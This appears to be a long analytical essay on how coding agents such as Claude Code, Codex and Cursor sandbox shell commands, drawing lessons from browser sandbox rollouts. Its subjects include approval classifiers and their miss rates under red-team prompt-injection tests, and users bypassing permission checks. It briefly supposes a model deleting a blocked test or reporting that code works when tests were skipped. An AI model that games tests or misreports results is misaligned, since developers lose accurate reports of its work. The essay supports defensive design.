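Until recently, turning on the sandbox also removed the permission prompts for commands inside it. Since version 2.1.324, sandboxed commands need approval by default, like any others, though developers can change this. Anthropic does not explain the change in its reference. The version numbers in Anthropic's release notes and in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* place it between 6 and 24 November 2026. Auto mode was already the default by then, so the classifier now probably reviews sandboxed commands too.

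### One package installation

Suppose a developer downloads a JavaScript project and asks Claude to run its tests. Claude first has to run `npm install`. This command downloads the packages that the project lists, writes them to the project folder, and may run installation scripts written by the packages' authors. What happens next depends on the settings:

| Claude Code settings | What happens to `npm install` |
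|---|---|
| Sandbox off, auto mode (the default) | The classifier normally allows it, and the scripts run with the developer's full rights |
| Sandbox on, auto mode | Claude names the package registry as a host the command needs; if the classifier agrees, the sandbox opens that host for this command alone |
| Sandbox on, Manual mode | The developer approves the command and then the connection |
| Strict mode | The same approvals apply, but Claude cannot retry outside the sandbox |
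| Strict mode with `strictAllowlist` | The sandbox refuses the connection without asking, unless the registry is on the permitted list |

Strict mode controls whether a command may leave the sandbox, but a separate setting controls which hosts a command may reach from inside, so strict mode alone does not block the download.

Now suppose the download works, but npm tries to cache the packages in the developer's home folder. Sandboxed commands normally can't write there, so the installation may fail. Under the permissive setting, Claude can ask to rerun the whole command outside the sandbox. If the user or the classifier approves, the installation succeeds, but the packages' scripts also run with full rights, even though npm only needed access to one more folder. Rerunning the command doesn't add the missing permission, so the next installation can fail in the same way.

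In strict mode, the installation fails until the developer identifies the cache folder as the cause and adds it to `allowWrite`, the list of extra writable folders. Installations then work, and the scripts stay inside the sandbox. The developer could instead exempt `npm *`, which takes less effort but removes the sandbox from a command that routinely runs strangers' code.

The other products handle `npm install` differently. Codex asks for approval, because its sandbox has no network access by default. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex avoids this request by installing packages in a setup phase that has network access. It then removes any stored secrets, and the model works offline by default. Gemini CLI's tool sandbox detects in advance that the command needs more access, and requests it for that run only.

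If the installation fails in Cursor's sandbox, the developer can skip it, run it once without restrictions, or add it to the list of commands that always run unrestricted. The last choice prevents further interruptions, so a busy developer has a good reason to pick it.

### What stops working

Claude Code's sandbox blocks local (Unix) sockets by default, including the one Docker commands use to control Docker's background service. On macOS, a developer can allow Docker's socket alone, but Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then control the whole Docker service. On Linux, the system call filter cannot distinguish between sockets, so the developer has to allow all of them or none. Exempting Docker commands from the sandbox is simpler, and Anthropic uses that as its standard example.

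Cursor's Linux sandbox causes a less obvious fault. Commands inside it appear to run as root, so a script that passes the current user's ID to Docker passes the wrong one. Cursor provides the real ID in a separate variable, but developers have to change their scripts to use it.

An agent's sandbox can also fail when the agent runs inside a container, because an ordinary Docker container may not allow the operations that set up a second sandbox. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case, which exposes more information about other processes to commands. OpenAI recommends relying on the container and turning off Codex's own sandbox.

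**Version control.** Codex makes a project's .git folder read-only, so making a commit requires approval to leave the sandbox. Zed, an editor that also sandboxes its agent by default, does not let the agent even request write access to .git. The folder can contain hooks, which Git later runs outside the sandbox. Until about the start of December 2026, a bug in Claude Code on macOS made sandboxed Git commands fail on every secure website if a company's extra certificate file contained blank lines.

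On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so a test cannot use that address to reach a database running outside the sandbox. On macOS, commands cannot open a port for a development server or connect directly to one until the developer changes a setting.

Many command-line tools written in Go, including GitHub's and Google Cloud's, cannot check website certificates inside Claude Code's macOS sandbox. Anthropic advises most users to exempt the tools that fail from the sandbox. In *How do I disable sandbox when agent wants to run commands?*, a user of Cursor 1.7.46 complained that no Go tools worked in its sandbox. The model kept trying to run them there anyway, which wasted the user's time and money, and a standing instruction not to use the sandbox did not reliably stop it.

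Chromium's Linux sandbox needs user namespaces, and Firefox's also uses them. Claude Code's sandbox does not let commands create user namespaces, so a test that opens a web page in Chromium can fail because Chromium's sandbox cannot start. Since version 2.1.305, developers can let commands create them, but Anthropic warns that none of the Claude Code sandbox's restrictions will then reliably stop a malicious command.

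Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces through AppArmor, and this restriction also conflicted with Firefox's level 4. Most of the agents' Linux sandboxes depend on user namespaces. Cursor's desktop version installs the AppArmor profile it needs, but people using its command-line version or remote machines have to install a separate package. The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent platform that can use Codex, describes a similar failure on Ubuntu, where Codex's sandbox can stop with a "Permission denied" error before the shell starts. Cursor also needs Linux kernel 6.2 or later.

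**Windows.** Claude Code, Cursor and Zed can sandbox commands on Windows only inside WSL, which runs Linux within Windows. Codex has a native Windows sandbox. By default it gives commands a private desktop, as Firefox does for content processes, and OpenAI recommends turning this off only for compatibility. Codex also supported the first version of WSL until Codex 0.115, which moved its Linux sandbox to bubblewrap.

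To protect the rest of the computer, Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox runs commands at low integrity and puts the same low label on the files and folders they need to change. The labels remain after the session ends, so other low-integrity programs may be able to change the project's files. Developers who know about the labels can restore the normal ones by hand.

Some faults come from the settings rather than the restrictions. In *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user of Cursor 2.5.17 on Windows reported that the editor still displayed the list of exempt commands although it had no effect. In May 2026, other users of Cursor's forum reported that the sandbox could not run any command because it lacked access to the zsh shell, and that sandboxed processes kept running after the editor closed. These are individual complaints, so they don't show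 how often such faults occur.

### How the defaults changed

Codex has included a sandbox in its ordinary settings since its early versions. In *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, Vaughan (2026) maps the three presets offered before mid-2025 to the current settings. The most cautious preset, "suggest", corresponds to a read-only sandbox in which Codex asks before running anything except trusted commands. The current default in version-controlled folders matches the middle preset, "auto-edit", which lets the model change project files and run commands there without asking.

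OpenAI also requires the sandbox for its own staff. The settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* prohibit full access, allow connections to expected sites and require approval for unfamiliar ones. They also make each employee's entire development folder writable, so that Codex can move between projects without asking for approval. OpenAI chose this broad exemption once for everyone, whereas a developer who clicks "Add to allowlist" chooses in the middle of a task.

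Cursor at first used a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users had put overly broad entries on it, such as the zsh shell, which can run any other command. Even `find`, which looks harmless, gave the agent more power than users intended. Cursor decided that a sandbox would work better than an extremely detailed list. The rollout began in version 2.0 with only macOS users on individual plans. By May 2026 the sandbox was the default on macOS, Linux and Windows.

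Claude Code already had sandbox settings in October 2025, when Anthropic's documentation suggested exempting both Git and Docker. The sandbox has remained optional, while the approval rules have changed a great deal:

| When | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Asks before every file change and shell command |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode begins as a preview for Team customers |
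| July 2026 | Auto mode becomes available to everyone; a new setting turns off file restrictions but keeps network restrictions |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for individual and Team plans |
| From version 2.1.283 | Auto mode becomes the default on all plans |
| November 2026 | Sandboxed commands need approval by default |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the original default "purposefully conservative" and presented auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks. In an engineering article, Anthropic explained that it had not simply relied on the sandbox because it considered sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance". Users had to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needed the network or the host computer broke the isolation.

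The July setting removes some of that maintenance. *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists it among the main additions in that release. With the setting on, commands can read and write any file that the developer can, but still cannot connect to unapproved hosts. It suits developers who worry more about leaked code than about damaged files. It would solve the npm cache problem, but only by removing all file protection. A project's own settings cannot turn it on.

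Anthropic and Cursor both noticed that users tired of approval prompts had approved far too much in advance. Cursor responded by limiting what commands could do, and Anthropic by having another model decide what to approve. The two remedies can work together, but only Cursor's limits the damage when the approver makes a mistake.

### What the figures on permission prompts measure

Anthropic published the most detailed figures when it announced the August change. They cover how people respond to permission prompts and how auto mode compares, but not how many prompts a sandbox removes.

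Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic engineering article. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they read closely, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Both figures are some evidence that users approve commands carelessly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules covered any code run in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything.

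Anthropic then tested the reviewers directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
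| Blocked by this reviewer only | 6 | 800 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence that people stop reading prompts when they are frequent, and that showing fewer may make the remaining ones more useful. The size of the gap is less certain for ordinary work, because the testers knew they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. They may have been less careful than a developer with access to a company's database.

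Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

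Neither comparison includes the harmless commands that the classifier blocks. The payroll company Gusto reported a denial in about 10% of its sessions, but did not say how many were mistakes. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, so wrongly blocked commands can bring the prompts back.

Outside testers have examined auto mode, but Anthropic arranged their work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes in response, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid harmful instructions in material that the agent read, trying 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its own automatic reviewer.

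The Codex result is weak evidence about Codex's sandbox. Trajectory Labs gave both agents tools for controlling a web browser, and OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks. A sandbox around shell commands does not restrict what an agent does through a browser running outside it.

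## What the browser rollouts imply for an agent's default

Eight of the browser rollouts are compared below. The times run from the first recorded attempt or test build to the stable release.

| Restriction | Time to stable release | Cause of breakage | How developers found it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox on Linux: reading files | About four months | Fonts and custom styles outside the permitted folders | Reports from Nightly users | Exceptions for specific folders |
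| Firefox on Linux: X11 | Almost two years | Pages drew graphics and form controls through X11 | Developers' trials and an automated test | Drawing moved to other processes |
| Firefox on Windows: separate desktop | More than two years | Libraries injected by antivirus products | Crash reports from Nightly and Beta | Some libraries blocked, and less use of windows in the process |
| Firefox on Windows: level 8 | More than seven years | Speed, copy-protected video and an injected library | Nightly trials | Graphics and video moved out, and an exemption for machines with the library |
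| Firefox's GPU process: level 1 | Almost six years | Headsets, menus, the shader cache and a mouse utility | Mostly Nightly users | A separate headset process, shared memory, a cache exemption and a release note |
| Firefox's GPU process: stricter token | Still in test versions after two years | Fonts in unusual folders | Crash reports, user reports and speed tests | Backouts, then a proposed rule for those fonts |
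| Chromium's network service on Windows | Unfinished after seven years | Sign-in and traffic filters | Developers, users and other software makers | A looser container, excluded machines and a fallback |
| Chrome 78: unsigned libraries | Eleven weeks | Security software | Canary users, then Stable users | A six-week pause and an opt-out |

These times depend heavily on where the count starts. Level 8 took more than seven years from Owen's first attempt, but only eight months from its arrival in Nightly. The comparison also over-represents restrictions that caused problems, because those that ship without problems leave few bug reports to study. It can therefore show how restrictions fail, but not how often they do.

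The remedies suggest five practices: tighten one resource at a time, measure violations before enforcing a rule, prefer narrow exemptions to a general off switch, give exemptions an end date, and move needed operations out of the restricted process. Browser developers could follow them because they owned most of the code they were restricting and could collect data from millions of similar installations. Coding-agent developers have neither advantage, but a person or a model is usually there to respond when their sandbox blocks something.

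### Tightening one resource at a time

Mozilla separated its restrictions mainly so that developers could trace faults. Separating them matters less in an agent's sandbox, because a blocked command usually fails within seconds and the sandbox can report which folder or host it blocked. A developer can therefore often find the cause even if several restrictions took effect together.

Adding restrictions in separate steps also has a drawback, because a partial sandbox can break software without protecting anyone. Mozilla hesitated over its first Linux filter for that reason. Claude Code's option to drop file restrictions but keep network restrictions seems to leave a way to steal data. A malicious installation script could not send the developer's SSH key to a stranger directly, but it could add a line to ~/.bashrc that sends the key the next time the developer opens a terminal, unless something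 else protects that file. If only file writes were restricted, the script could read the key and send it immediately.

An agent's default should therefore restrict writing and the network together, and tighten reading later. The vendor can still limit the first release to some of its users, as Cursor did when it started with macOS users on individual plans. When Chrome 78 broke, however, most of the crash reports came from companies, according to a ZDNet report quoted in Slashdot's *Symantec Antivirus Crashed Chrome 78*. A trial that leaves companies out spares them the disruption but delays finding faults that affect them, so the vendor would need some companies to volunteer.

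### Measuring before enforcing

In the third quarter of 2024, Chromium's developers were looking for a way to count sandbox violations on users' Macs. They have to keep a broad rule when they cannot tell who depends on it, but with these counts they could remove unused rules and narrow the rest. They had reported no result by early 2026.

Even a trial that blocks nothing can cause faults. Chrome's developers wanted to stop public websites from reaching devices on a home or office network, such as routers. They had Chrome send each device a permission request first, and planned only to show a warning if the device did not grant it. They had to roll back the first attempt in early 2022 because of several bugs, including one that affected partly cached downloads.

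Collecting violation logs is harder for agent vendors than for browser vendors, because an agent's logs contain private data. A browser's log mostly lists system files and system calls that are similar on every machine. An agent's log would contain commands, project names, internal server addresses and sometimes passwords that a developer typed into a command. A vendor could reasonably collect much less: the type of resource refused, the name of the program if it is on a public list of common tools, and whether the user turned the sandbox off afterwards. This would show that npm often fails to write to its cache, for example, without revealing anything about a company's own build script.

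A coding agent could enforce a strict sandbox from the start and use the log of refusals to suggest permissions. The full log could stay on the developer's computer. Enforcing the rules immediately would be safer than spending the first week in a project only recording what the sandbox would have refused, because commands would run without protection that week and a malicious package installed then would have its behaviour recorded as normal.

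Neither kind of log would catch every fault. Suppose a project's tests skip themselves when they cannot reach a database. The sandbox blocks the connection, so the test command skips them all and reports no errors, and the model tells the developer that the code works. The log records the refused connection but doesn't mark it as important. Faults in Firefox's GPU process were similarly easy to miss when it fell back to software drawing, because pages still looked fine.

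### Narrow exemptions

Mozilla's latest attempt to tighten the GPU process sandbox shows how a vendor can justify an exemption. In 2025 Owen put the stricter token back into Nightly, and Mozilla withdrew it three times before it stayed in for Firefox 144. The token caused crashes and garbled text, and it slowed startup badly on machines that used the graphics card. In one test of how long the first window takes to appear, removing the token lowered the score from 725.50 to 320.92, according to Mozilla's *Use USER_LIMITED for the Windows GPU process sandbox on Nightly*.

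Owen traced the font faults to people who keep fonts outside the standard folders, often with a font manager. Web pages could not use those fonts anyway, because the content process had no access to them. But the parent process, which laid out drop-down menus, could read them, and it sent the GPU process text to draw in a font that the GPU process could not open.

Owen proposed letting the GPU process read the fonts listed in the Windows registry, or the folders that contain them. Only the user, administrators and Windows itself can change that list, so an attacker who could add a false entry would already have at least the user's access.

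Asking who can add to the list of exemptions is a useful test for agents too. If a downloaded project can add to it, a malicious project can exempt itself. Claude Code already ignores a project's own exemptions when a company imposes strict mode. Sandboxed commands should also be unable to edit the settings file.

Agents also tend to grant exemptions that are too broad. Mozilla gave one process access to some fonts and left its other restrictions in place, whereas exempting `npm *` lifts every sandbox restriction on those commands. Vendors can make narrower exemptions easier by shipping permissions for the caches of common tools, as Mozilla ships exceptions for PulseAudio and Nix. For less common tools, the model can read the error and propose access to a single folder, if someone other than the model approves it.

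### End dates

Exemptions outlast the faults that prompted them. Chrome's opt-out from the library check lasted about four years, and AdGuard's registry files keep the network sandbox off until someone removes them.

A browser vendor sets a deadline because it expects other companies to fix their software by then, but this only partly works. When Google restored the library check after the six-week pause, BornCity's *Chrome 79* warned that the crashes had returned for people with incompatible software.

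With agents, there is often nothing to fix. A developer who needs Docker today will need it next year, and a deadline on the exemption would only bring back the same prompt, which the developer would approve without reading. Tying an exemption to a project or a session makes more sense. An agent could also retry an exempted command inside the sandbox after an update and drop the exemption if the command succeeds, as Chrome retries its network sandbox with each major version. Retrying suits tests and builds but is dangerous for a command that publishes a website, because the sandbox might stop it halfway.

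### Moving the operation out

Remoting did the most to make strict browser sandboxes possible, but it takes a lot of work even when developers own the code. Chromium had the beginnings of a Windows sandbox for its network service in late 2018. By 2021 the developers had found that the type of sandbox used for renderers interfered with Windows sign-in, and they were switching to a Less Privileged AppContainer (LPAC). Over the next two years they worked on having other processes open network connections on the service's behalf.

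In 2023 the team stopped work on a network sandbox for Android because a separate process would have used too many resources. It also did not finish moving Kerberos sign-in out of the service on ChromeOS, and said this left "a big sandbox hole".

An agent vendor cannot rewrite Docker, Git or a company's deployment script, but it can sometimes put a small broker around them. Codex, for example, has to ask before it commits. It could instead offer the model a commit tool that runs outside the sandbox and accepts only a message and a list of files. The tool would have to turn off the project's hooks. Otherwise a sandboxed command could change a script that a hook runs, and the next commit would run it with the developer's full rights.

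Developers already have a broker for SSH keys, ssh-agent, which holds the key and signs login requests so that Git can reach a server without reading the key file. A sandbox could block the key file and allow only the local socket that connects to ssh-agent. A malicious command could still use ssh-agent to log in to a server, so the list of permitted hosts has to limit which servers it can reach. Claude Code's Linux sandbox, however, cannot allow one local socket without allowing them all.

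Package installation is easier to separate. The cloud version of Codex, for example, does it in a setup phase that has network access. But many tasks mix installation with other work. A repair may turn out to need another package halfway through, and then the setup phase has to run again.

### Responding to a block

When a sandbox mistakenly makes text blank in a browser, the user has no way to report the mistake to the sandbox, but an agent can often try something else. If a sandbox blocks a package download, for example, the agent may find that the package is already installed, or write the few lines of code it needed from the package.

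Google uses this in Chrome's built-in agent, which browses websites for the user. A second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. Google's *Chrome Security* explains that after a veto, the first model receives feedback and replans, and that control can return to the user after repeated failures. The checking model receives only a description of the action, so text on a malicious page cannot influence it directly.

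This makes a wrong block less harmful for an agent than for a browser, but it still does some harm. The Cursor user whose Go tools failed paid for the model's repeated attempts. To finish the task, a model may also switch to a worse method, such as deleting the test that the sandbox stopped. The refusal should therefore name the blocked resource and the permitted alternatives.

Agents could also refuse some requests without asking the user. In early 2021 Chromium began using a service that suppresses permission prompts when the user is very unlikely to agree. This left users with 20 to 30% fewer prompts to answer or dismiss. An agent could likewise refuse a request to read SSH keys during a routine test, and tell the model to continue without them.

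### Strict or permissive

A strict default protects people who never open the settings, including those who don't know that an installation script can read their keys. Complaints come mainly from the people it interrupts, as with Chrome's network sandbox, so they are a poor argument against the default.

Strict defaults also push other software makers to adapt. Several security suppliers and the developers of X-Mouse Button Control and Wine fixed their software only after a browser change had broken it. A permissive agent gives the makers of development tools no similar reason to act. One agent vendor has far less influence than Chrome, but the pressure would be stronger if several vendors imposed the same limits, because a tool maker could then fix its program once for all of them.

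Google's practice also supports strictness. *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the agents that search Chrome's code for security bugs run on locked-down machines without general internet access. Each network request has to match a list by both program and destination. Google never runs the models in an unrestricted mode, and it limits their access to files outside the source code folders. But these agents read code that Google already has and rarely need an unfamiliar package, so the same sandbox would be much more disruptive for a developer starting a new project.

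The main argument for a permissive default is that people turn off protections that get in their way. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which is some evidence of this. But those users were reacting to prompts rather than to a sandbox, and fewer people might try to bypass a sandbox that replaces prompts.

Mozilla's developers also repeatedly chose to ship a weak sandbox rather than delay. Before the GPU sandbox reached Beta, Martin wondered whether to tighten its file access first. A colleague said there was no need to wait, and Mozilla put it into Beta 109 unchanged, which gave users some protection sooner. The danger is that the weak version stays in place. The stricter token that Parks had chosen for the same process in 2017 was still in test versions in late 2025. A permissive default is easier to defend if the vendor has already decided what will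 follow it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox wrongly blocks 1% of commands, independently and with equal probability. A session of 50 commands then has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of avoiding every wrong block, so 39.5% of such sessions would have at least one. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the share of sessions with a wrong block falls to 4.9%.

Real blocks would cluster, because a tool that fails once usually fails again. If the sandbox blocks 20% of commands in 5% of projects and none elsewhere, the overall block rate is still 1%, but only about 5% of sessions are affected, and those are nearly unusable. In that case, the vendor should fix the few tools that fail and keep the default.

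Suppose a strict default stops 90% of harmful actions while it is on, and a looser one stops 70%. If users turn off the strict default in 50% of sessions and the looser one in 10%, the strict default stops 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of harmful actions overall, and the looser one stops 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. The strict default would do better only if users turned it off in fewer than 30% of sessions, since 0.9 × 0.7 is also 63%.

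This calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally common in sessions with and without the sandbox, that disabling it removes all protection for the whole session, and that every harmful action matters equally. Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change | Strict default stops | Looser default stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 63% |
| Users disable the strict sandbox in only 20% of sessions | 72% | 63% |
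| Sessions without a sandbox contain 70% of harmful actions under the strict default and 20% under the looser one | 27% | 56% |
| Users of the strict sandbox switch to the looser one instead of turning it off | 80% | 63% |

The unequal spread of harm in the third row is plausible, because installing unfamiliar packages is risky and likely to trigger blocks. The last row matters most for design. Even if half of sessions leave the strict setting, the strict default is better as long as the setting they move to stops more than 36% of harmful actions. The vendor can influence which setting they move to by making a single extra permission the easiest response to a block.

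The comparison also depends on how long the sandbox stays off once a user disables it. If users disable it only after a wrong block, and only 39.5% of sessions have one, then a disabling rate of 50% is possible only if the setting carries over from earlier sessions. If the sandbox came back on at the start of each session, the rate could not exceed 39.5%. The strict default would then be the better choice unless users turned the sandbox off in more than about three-quarters of the sessions that had a wrong block.

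### Faster bug discovery and the cost of waiting

Browser developers could spend years on a restriction partly because attackers also needed time to find bugs. AI has reduced that time. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

The increase mostly reflects better searching, since Google built agents to find the bugs and others to draft fixes. Each fix removes a way in, which makes it less risky to leave a process without a sandbox. But attackers can search with similar models, and they can also read a fix in Chromium's public code and attack people who don't have it yet. Google's median delay between publishing a fix and releasing it fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, and by July 2026 it was trying out two security releases a week. Users still have to restart the browser to get a fix. Until they do, a sandbox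 limits what an attacker can gain from a bug Google has already fixed. It also limits what an attacker can gain from bugs nobody has reported.

On balance, waiting to tighten the sandbox has probably become riskier for browsers. The wait may also become shorter, because Google expects AI to speed up some projects that would previously have taken years. A stricter token would not stop attacks through one of the bugs Google's agents found, which for more than 13 years could have let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files for it.

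The case against waiting is stronger for coding agents than for browsers. Faster bug discovery will help vendors fix flaws in their sandboxes and in common tools, but it will help much less when a model misunderstands a request or follows instructions hidden in a file. The resulting command may use every program as intended, in which case no patch to those programs would stop it. The developer therefore needs the sandbox even if the programs have no bugs.

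### A default in stages

These considerations favour turning the sandbox on now with limits that most projects can tolerate, and tightening it on a published schedule:

| Stage | New restriction | Permissions to prepare first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing outside the project and connecting to unfamiliar hosts | Common package caches and package sites |
| 2 | Reading SSH keys and other known credential files | ssh-agent or a similar broker |
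| 3 | Reading the rest of the home folder | Compilers, libraries and settings that developers keep there |

The first stage resembles what Codex and Cursor already do. The second would break few builds but many deployments, because deployments need credentials. The third is the hardest, and Firefox's experience with fonts suggests that this stage's list of exceptions would keep growing.

The vendor should decide in advance what would justify each step of the rollout. Google apparently set no such test for ending its pause after Chrome 78. An agent vendor could require, for example, that the sandbox wrongly block fewer than one command in 1,000. Counting the blocks that users override would not measure this, because people approve nearly everything. The vendor would need volunteers who let reviewers examine a sample of their refused commands. It should also track how many users turn the whole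 sandbox off and check whether those users share a tool. If they do, the vendor can relax one rule for that tool, as Owen did for machines with one incompatible library, and keep the stage in place for everyone else.
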